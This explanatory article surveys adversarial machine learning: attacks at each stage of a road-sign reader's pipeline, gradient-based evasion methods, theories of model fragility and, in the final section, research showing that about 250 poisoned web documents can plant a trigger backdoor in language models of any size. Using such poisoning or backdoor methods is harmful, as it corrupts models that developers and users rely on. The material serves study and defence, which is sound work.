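# Adversarial attacks across the machine learning pipeline and why small input changes can have serious consequences

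## The machine learning pipeline and the ways it can be attacked

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. An adversarial attack is a change to the data, model or surroundings of such a system that is meant to make it fail. The study of these attacks, called adversarial machine learning, is older than the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on live inputs back to 1988. It dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it, and the field grew quickly after that.

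The machine learning pipeline runs from collecting data through training, storing and running a model to retraining it on new data. Much of the research examines the trained model in isolation, but *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) lists known attacks on the pipeline from its first phase to its last.

### A sign reader, stage by stage

A car's sign reader is a good example because it is now common. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to carry intelligent speed assistance, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The system works out the current speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. The best versions combine a camera with satellite positioning and digital maps.

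**Collection.** The developer starts by gathering photographs of road signs. Anyone who can get a picture into the collection can interfere, and that may be many people. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that models need so much data that developers automate and outsource the gathering, which leaves little trustworthy human supervision. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and put different images there.

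**Labelling.** People then label each photograph, for example as "stop" or "50". A labelling contractor, or an intruder who can edit the label file, could change some "30" labels to "80" without altering the photographs.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the labels. Training is expensive, so many developers pay another company to do it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) simulated a dishonest contractor. They added training images of signs that carried a small mark, such as a yellow Post-it note, and gave those images false labels. The resulting model read stop signs as speed limits when the mark was present, but its accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. A customer who tests the model on held-back photographs will therefore accept it unless one of them happens to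 show the mark. The flaw also survived further training. After Gu and colleagues retrained the model, which had learned from American signs, on Swedish ones, it still performed 25% worse on average when the mark appeared.

**Storage.** The finished model is a file of numbers stored on the developer's servers, perhaps in a public download repository, and finally in the car's memory. An employee, the repository's operator or an intruder with a stolen password could replace or edit the file, and an attacker who can disturb the memory could change single bits. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the infrastructure used to build and run models, describes IBM research on several widely used commercial platforms, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. This route requires ordinary hacking skill more than knowledge of machine learning.

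At the sensing stage, a car's camera turns light into pixels. An attacker can interfere here without access to the system's computers, by putting a sticker on a road sign or projecting an image of one onto a wall or road.

**Live prediction.** The model turns the pixels into an output such as "50". An attacker with access to the car's electronics could alter the image between the camera and the model. An attacker could also tamper with outside material that the system consults, such as the sign reader's digital map or the documents from which a hospital chatbot retrieves its facts. A person who can edit those documents can influence the chatbot's answers.

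In the action stage, other software converts the model's output into a warning or a change of speed. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) traces the whole process for an autonomous car, from video image to pixels to "stop sign" to stopping, and lists tampering with the output as a possible attack. The software around the model can also be vulnerable when no one tampers with the output. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. The vulnerabilities they found were often in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models.

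**Retraining.** Signs change, so the developer updates the model from time to time. If the new training images come from cars on the road, a person who defaces signs also supplies training data. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues document also targeted retraining. In 2016, users took less than a day to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. In both cases, the attackers prepared their material after the system was first released and relied on it continuing to learn.

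### What attackers do, want, control and know

The NIST taxonomy gives these interventions standard names. Evasion is an attack on the inputs of a model already in use. The change to the input is called a perturbation, and a changed input that makes the model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. Data poisoning alters a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the Post-it note on the stop sign. Supply-chain attacks exploit a developer's dependence on data, models or software from elsewhere. These categories overlap because a backdoor is defined by what the model has learned to do, and a supply-chain attack by how the flaw got in. For example, the dishonest contractor in *BadNets* used poisoned data to plant a backdoor and delivered it through the supply chain.

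Attacks also differ in how long their damage lasts. An adversarial example does not change the model or affect other inputs, as *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) notes, whereas altered weights stay in place for every later input. In *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that adversarial examples occur only at prediction, while backdoor attacks span the periods before training, during training and in use, and weight attacks span all stages after training. They conclude that isolated defences cannot stop an attacker who works at several stages. For example, vetting the training photographs does not prevent someone from editing the weight file later.

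NIST classifies attackers' goals by the property they want to break. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the outputs they want, such as reading a 30 sign as 80. In an availability breakdown, the attacker denies other people timely and reliable service, for instance by making the sign reader too erratic to use. Developers who monitor accuracy will usually notice poisoning meant to cause an availability breakdown, because it degrades the model's overall performance. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, in which a user bypasses the owner's restrictions. Privacy attacks, which extract training data or the model itself, are a large subject of their own and seldom cause the physical harm discussed here.

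Access means the parts of the system that the attacker can control or query. For models that classify or predict, NIST distinguishes control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. It also counts query access, which means submitting inputs and observing the answers. NIST includes a limit on label control as well. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker can supply examples but somebody else labels them, so the poison has to work under a correct label. For generative systems, NIST adds control of resources, such as the web pages that a chatbot reads. Planting a backdoor through data requires unusually broad access, since the attacker must control both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger.

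Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Researchers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case, even though these attacks may look unrealistic. Keeping a model's internals secret gives limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model, compute an attack on it and use that attack on the real target, which is called a transfer attack. An attacker can also query the target repeatedly, and recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore be a useful defence. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component, and therefore recommend that a system stop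 answering after several suspicious inputs.

### What counts as small

Most definitions of an adversarial example require a small perturbation, and the usual measure comes from image research. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, the attacker must keep |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, where ε is low enough that a person doesn't notice the change. A yellow sticker on a red sign exceeds this limit at the pixels it covers, and is small only in that it covers little of the sign.

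Researchers have had to find other units for measuring attacks that don't involve images. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) adapts the per-pixel limit used for images to stored models by limiting the change to each weight. This is partly because weights already shift slightly when software rounds them for different hardware, so a backdoor made of equally small shifts could pass for rounding error. Attacks on memory are easier to measure by the number of bits changed, while poisoning is measured by the share of the data or the number of documents poisoned.

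| Unit of "small" | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Bound on each pixel | No pixel changes by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 |
| Area of a sticker | The Post-it note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign |
| Share of measurements | One in every thousand observations that go into a weather forecast |
| Number of documents | Five false pages among the thousands that a hospital chatbot can retrieve |
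| Number of bits | A single 0 that becomes a 1 in a stored weight |
| Cost to the attacker | Fewer than 1,000 queries to a black-box model |

Most of these measures can't be converted into one another. Changing one bit in a model with millions of weights alters a tiny fraction of the file but may change one weight enormously, and neither amount can be compared with a share of weather observations. Cost is the only unit that applies at every stage, and it is also the hardest to measure.

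Evtimov and colleagues argue that the pixel rule, which limits attackers to small changes in pixel values, describes almost nobody who attacks deployed systems. Most such attackers cannot make fine changes to individual pixels, and they need not limit themselves to fine changes. Incidents collected by NIST support this. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images. In another case, US prosecutors described a man who used wigs to help get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service. A proof that a model withstands every change below ε is a real result about the model, but it may have little bearing on attacks like these. The pixel rule remains useful because it is exact, which lets researchers compare models and prove things about them.

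### Accident and attack, output and harm

Signs also get dirty, cameras face the sun and every sensor adds some noise. More generally, a distribution shift occurs whenever the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, whether or not anyone intended the difference. Papernot and colleagues treat most attacks as a special case in which an adversary creates the mismatch on purpose. Dirt falls at random, so a test on a thousand dirty signs gives a fair estimate of how often dirt will cause an error. That estimate does not apply to attacks, because an attacker searches for an arrangement of marks that causes an error, however rare it is.

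It is hard to tell attacks and ordinary failures apart from inside the system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets rules for speed assistance, mentions vandalised and manipulated signs alongside bad weather. It requires a warning light when the system detects that something is obscuring its sensor, except in passing conditions such as sun glare. A doctored sign would not switch on that light, because the camera still works and captures the altered sign clearly.

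The same regulation distinguishes the "applicable" speed limit, which is the legal one, from the "perceived" limit, which is the one the system has worked out, and this distinction applies far beyond cars. If the two differ, the model has produced a wrong output, which is a model-level error. What the car and its driver then do is a system-level outcome. If the legal limit is 30 km/h and the system perceives 80, a car that only gives warnings will give none, but the driver can still read the sign. If the limit is 80 and the system perceives 30, a car with speed control will try to slow down on a fast road, and the driver has to override it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, therefore means little unless one knows whether that goal is a wrong output or an effect on the car's behavior. *BadNets* cites an experiment in which attackers who poisoned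 10% of the training data caused errors on a chosen class 99% of the time. That is a model-level rate, and a routine accuracy test would probably have kept the model out of any product.

The system around a model can reduce the effect of an error or make it worse. Evtimov and colleagues observed that, in video, physical adversarial examples tend to fool a model in some frames but not others, so software that compares frames may catch them. A mismatch between the map and the camera can also indicate an error, although the European Commission wants a numerical sign on the road to take precedence over anything stored in the car. That rule helps when the map is out of date, but it also gives an altered sign priority over a correct map. Errors grow when one model acts on another's output without checking it. They can also grow in a closed loop, where the system's actions change its next inputs.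 For example, a car that steers slightly wrong gets its next picture of the road from the wrong position.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage to property or the environment. Whether a model that reads road signs is safety-critical depends on how it is used. A council could use it to make an inventory of signs from street photographs, and a clerk would lose a few minutes to a misread sign. When the model is used for speed assistance, European rules keep the driver responsible at all times and require only a "best-effort" aid. If a manufacturer connects the same model to a car that drives itself, no driver has the job of noticing the mistake.

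## How a small change becomes a large error

An image classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few scores and picks the label with the highest score. To change the result, an attacker has to shift the scores enough that a different label scores highest. No single pixel needs to change much, because the model adds up many small effects.

### Adding up small changes

The simplest model of this kind computes one score,

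w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. It might answer "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best strategy is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total movement is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

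A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each input then moves the score by only about 0.00004, but together they move it by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In a model that converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, that is enough to raise its confidence in "stop sign" from 5% to 95%.

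Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input is equally likely to go up or down by 1/255, most of the effects cancel, and what remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is about 0.015, roughly 388 times smaller than the effect of the chosen change. Doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many inputs and doubles this ratio to 776.

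*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for random changes in any direction. With d inputs, the chance that a random change achieves at least a fraction τ of the best movement possible for its overall length is at most 2·exp(−τ²d/2). For the 150,528 inputs above, the chance of reaching even 2% of the best movement is less than one in a trillion. A tester who adds random noise to images will therefore almost never find the direction an attacker would choose.

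Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this arithmetic into an attack on neural networks. A neural network is not a single weighted sum. But for any given image, the software that trains it can also compute how much the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, which plays the part of w in the neighbourhood of that image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

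x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The method needs only one gradient calculation, and for a linear model it finds exactly the worst change. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They let each pixel change by a quarter of its full range, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable to a person. They also tested whether training with random noise protects a network. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, while networks trained with two kinds of noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

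In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so following only the gradient at the starting point can lead in the wrong direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small FGSM step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name.

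The extra steps matter. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained to resist such changes, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the accuracy was as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A developer who tested only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. For a few images, Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. A different kind of attack still might, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack.

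### Why trained networks are so sensitive

The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up, but researchers still disagree about why training produces weights that let these changes add up to a wrong answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to networks being nearly linear, whereas earlier researchers had suspected that deep networks were too irregular. Designers choose components that respond in nearly straight lines because they make networks easier to train. But in a nearly linear network, as in a weighted sum, many small input changes can add up to a large change in the output. The main evidence for this view is that FGSM, which treats the network as linear, works so well.

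*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the linear account of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their response consists of flat pieces joined at creases. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and there were more creases in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version, but a path can cross many shallow creases and still keep roughly the same slope. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to arrive at similar examples. The response is probably close to linear very near an image but not further out.

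*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks to the data to explain why a model's weights point where they do. It defines a feature as any function f of the input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Some features may be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of cats, although people do not notice it and an attacker could easily add it to a photograph of a dog. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour robust features, such as ears, over the texture.

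To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took training photographs from CIFAR-10, perturbed each one slightly until an existing network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like dogs labelled "cat" and trucks labelled "bird". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps classify ordinary photographs.

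This account also explains transfer attacks. Two networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same faint features, and a change that exploits those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, but they also found many adversarial examples that the theory does not cover. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation hardly affected the copies, they classed it as a "bug", meaning a blind spot of one network rather than a feature of the data. At a limit of one brightness step, about 64% of the successful attacks left the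 copies' outputs nearly unchanged by their measure, compared with 0.2% at eight steps. The smallest attacks often exploit accidents of a single training run, while larger ones exploit something that similar models share, which makes the larger ones more useful to an attacker who cannot see inside the target.

### Geometry and crowded representations

Other explanations start from the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions, where each input counts as one dimension. In such a space, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses this fact to prove that, for any model that classifies points on a sphere, the share of points it misclassifies limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. If a model is wrong on 1% of a sphere with 150,528 dimensions, that average distance is at most about 0.6% of the radius, while two random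 points are typically 141% of the radius apart. The networks in the study came close to the theoretical limit, so only a lower error rate could have increased the average distance much.

Some theorems guarantee that adversarial examples exist for image classifiers, assuming that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels but not what the pictures show. As resolution rose, the classes became concentrated in exponentially smaller regions. Under those conditions, the theorems no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

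As resolution increased, attacks needed steadily less distortion to achieve a given rate of wrong outputs, even against networks designed for robustness. Forcing one particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and that difference also shrank. The choice of label matters in a system that reads road signs, because reading 30 as 80 is much more dangerous than reading it as "no entry". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks. The linear arithmetic also implies that more inputs make attacks easier, so the trend does not settle which explanation is right.

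In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For a standard network with 150,528 inputs, there were more than 130,000 such directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. The images the network classifies as cats therefore form a region that extends in nearly every direction. This region comes close to almost any image, so a small change to a picture of a dog will usually make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller class regions were harder to attack, although even the most robust ones had regions far larger than the natural classes.

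The method may account for part of that figure, because each search began with noise, which varies in every direction, and stopped as soon as the network was confident. The result is strong evidence that almost any input lies close to one the network would classify as "cat". It is weaker evidence about what causes fragility, since a correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether large regions make networks fragile or only occur alongside fragility.

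Recent work on superposition looks inside the network for a mechanism. A network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal values. If it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some must overlap. Suppose the network represents an image as h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ says how strongly the concept is present. With directions of length 1, the value it reads off for concept j is

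vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other concepts i.

The second part, interference, stays small on ordinary images because few concepts are present at once. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping concepts so that their interference adds up, much as the small pixel changes did in the weighted sum.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small artificial networks, where the best attack can be calculated from the overlaps alone. PGD, which does not use that calculation, found almost the same attacks, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes score about 0). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between networks also depended on the overlaps. When the training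 data forced different networks into the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks on one worked on another, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed an image classifier's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

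In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider superposition a candidate for the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small models, more superposition made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody can adjust superposition directly in a real network. They also reinterpret the experiment with relabelled photographs, suggesting that if a perturbation works by activating many useful concepts at once, a new network could learn something true from it.

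These accounts are compatible, and each explains something the others do not. The feature account has the best experimental support, because the relabelling experiment could easily have failed and a second team reproduced it. However, it does not explain the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues found at the smallest perturbations. Superposition may be how networks store those fragile features, but so far the direct evidence comes mostly from artificial models.

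### Errors in a running system

A changed score does no harm until a system acts on it, and most systems act when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose a car brakes when its obstacle detector's score is above zero. The perturbation in the worked example can lower that score by 5.9. The car would then fail to brake for an obstacle that had scored 3, but would still brake for one that had scored 10. Most small errors therefore leave the decision unchanged, but a few reverse it, which is the largest error possible. If the score is close to zero, a change of 0.01 can be enough to stop the car from braking.

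Time adds another route. Let e(t) be a system's error at step t, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane. A simple model of how the error develops is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b·δ,

where δ is the perturbation, b is the effect that the perturbation has in a single step, and a is the share of the existing error that carries over to the next step. If the error starts at zero, then after t steps it is bδ(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹). The table gives the result in multiples of bδ.

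| Value of a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

When a is 0.9, the system removes a tenth of its error at every step, and the error settles at 10bδ. When a is 1.1, the error passes 1,100bδ after 50 steps, even though the perturbation is no larger and a single step looks almost the same. The two cases are hard to tell apart after only ten steps, so a short test can miss the difference. Real systems do not follow such a simple rule indefinitely, because a steering wheel has a maximum angle and a car eventually leaves the road. Still, the value of a often matters more than the size of δ. The atmosphere amplifies some disturbances in this way, which is the origin of the term "butterfly effect".

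Chosen perturbations also cause larger errors than random ones here. In the stable system with a = 0.9, a perturbation that switches sign at random from step to step typically produces an error of about 2.3bδ, while one that always has the same sign produces an error of 10bδ.

In this recursion, a and b stay fixed whatever state the system reaches. A system that has learned from examples may do worse, because its mistakes take it into situations the examples did not cover. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for a program that learns to copy an expert, for instance from recordings of a human driver. Suppose the program chooses a wrong action with probability p in the situations the expert meets. If each mistake affected only one step, a task of T steps would contain pT mistakes on average.

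When a program learns to drive by copying an expert, a mistake can take the car to a part of the road where the expert never drove. The program has no examples to follow there and, in the worst case, gets every remaining step wrong. Suppose the drive has T steps and the program makes a mistake with probability p at each step on familiar road. A mistake at the first step then makes all T steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes T − 1 steps wrong, and so on, for an average of about pT²/2 mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's formal bound on the extra loss is pT². With p = 0.001 and 100 steps, the program makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it always recovers at once and about 5 if it never recovers. With 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and about 20.

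Growth with the square of the task's length is the worst case. If the program gets back on course within k steps, the total is at most about pkT, which grows in proportion to the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that developers can often get close to this linear growth by letting the program act and asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. Neither result assumes an attacker, but an attacker who can choose when to act would cause the first mistake early or where recovery is hardest.

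### Unfamiliar conditions

A program that drifts off the expert's path causes its own distribution shift, because it starts to receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. External factors such as weather, wear and new places also cause shifts, and these can make an attack easier by moving inputs closer to a decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

Suppose the linear model described earlier, with its threshold at zero, gives an image of a stop sign a score of 4. One brightness step can move the score by 5.9, so an attacker needs about two-thirds of a step to hide the sign. If fog halves the image's contrast and the score falls to 2, about a third of a step is enough, even though the model is unchanged and still recognises the sign when nobody attacks it. Training tends to move familiar images away from the boundary, but it doesn't guarantee this for foggy ones. Some shifts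 in conditions will move an image further from the boundary, so the effect has to be measured.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked 706 image classifiers built to resist adversarial examples, using pictures that differed from the training data in 23 ways. Accuracy under attack fell severely on these unfamiliar pictures. The classifiers that resisted attacks best on familiar pictures also tended to do best on unfamiliar ones.

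Accuracy under attack can fall in unfamiliar conditions for two reasons. Models misread more pictures in these conditions even without an attack, and the measure counts those pictures as failures too. The shift may also make models more sensitive to small changes. To show that it does, one would have to measure how far pictures lie from the decision boundary, using only those the model still reads correctly.

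Newer studies mostly measure input shifts that no attacker caused. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test in which software tried to prove that a small classifier would keep its answer under every shear, or slant, up to a given strength. Of 100 images that the classifier had read correctly, the software found a proof for 76 at a strength of 0.1 and for only 4 at 0.2. The other 96 were not necessarily vulnerable, because the software stopped after 20 minutes, but the drop shows how abruptly a guarantee can be lost as conditions change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compares more than 40 classifiers as natural disturbances such as snow grow gradually stronger. The models' ranking can change as the disturbance grows, so the best model in light snow is not always the best in heavy snow.

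In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the risks from weather and attacks on one scale. They define risk as the average damage over all the conditions a model will meet, weighted by how likely each condition is. One of their scenarios is a city with frequent fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that somebody has tampered with a street sign. When they compared 20 classifiers, however, they scored fog, rain, sensor faults and attacks separately, so a weighted average of those scores doesn't measure the damage from an attack that happens in fog.

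An attack can also fail under conditions it wasn't designed for. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that worked on one network but not on its copies, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured them at random. About 86% returned to the correct label. By contrast, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label after the same changes.

Measurements on still images therefore support the claim that changing surroundings make models more sensitive, with the reservation about what the fall in accuracy means. For complete systems that operate while their surroundings change, the claim rests mainly on argument. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the safety case for a self-driving vehicle show that it will remain trustworthy as its environment and the threats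 change. This requirement is sensible, but it is not a measurement of how much a change of environment helps an attacker.

### Feedback, averaging and redundancy

The same mechanisms can also help the defender, and feedback is the clearest case. If an error would grow by a factor of 1.1 at each step without correction, a controller that measures the error and subtracts 0.2 of it at each step reduces the factor to 0.9. If each step also adds the same amount of new error, the total then settles at ten times that amount instead of growing without limit. This works only if the controller measures the true error. If an attacker has altered the measurement, the controller will steer towards the false value, and better feedback will make it reach that value faster.

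Averaging reduces errors that vary independently. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of frames averaged, so the average of 25 camera frames contains about a fifth as much noise as one frame. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a sticker that biases every frame in the same direction, but Evtimov and colleagues observed that physical attacks tend to work in only some frames.

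Redundancy depends on components failing independently. If an attack fools each of two models one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, it fools both one time in a hundred. If the models learned the same fragile features from similar data, it may fool both nearly one time in ten, and the second model adds little protection. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using diverse components and monitoring both the vehicle and its surroundings. But they warn engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise estimating the correlation from experiments where possible. They add that every extra component can make the system more complex and give attackers another target.

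## Poisoned training data in language models

Poisoned data can also affect multiple models trained on it, and language models are especially exposed because they learn largely from the public web. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on billions or trillions of tokens, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

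Anyone who publishes on the web can try to plant text in a language model's pretraining data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### 250 documents

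In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data in each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times.

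A poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

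A text has a perplexity of 50 if the model gave every token in it a one-in-50 chance. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, a share that shrinks as the models grow:

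| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

### Why more clean text does not dilute the poison

The likely reason is that clean text does not affect the backdoor. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so they hold no examples of what should normally follow it, and adding a billion more would not counteract the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest could offset any dilution that does occur.

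In the main experiment, model size and the amount of data mostly grew together. To compare the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, the researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and continued training it with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success rates were similar after the same number of them, even when their shares were very different. The stage of training also made little difference, as versions of Pythia from a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end all learned the backdoor after four batches containing only poisoned examples.

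The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, using the average gradient of the examples in it, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to one update instead of the fifty they would contribute to in separate batches. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. This would explain why the number of documents matters in practice. With batches of Pythia's size, 260 billion tokens fill about 124,000 batches, so nearly all of 250 scattered poisoned documents would land in separate batches.

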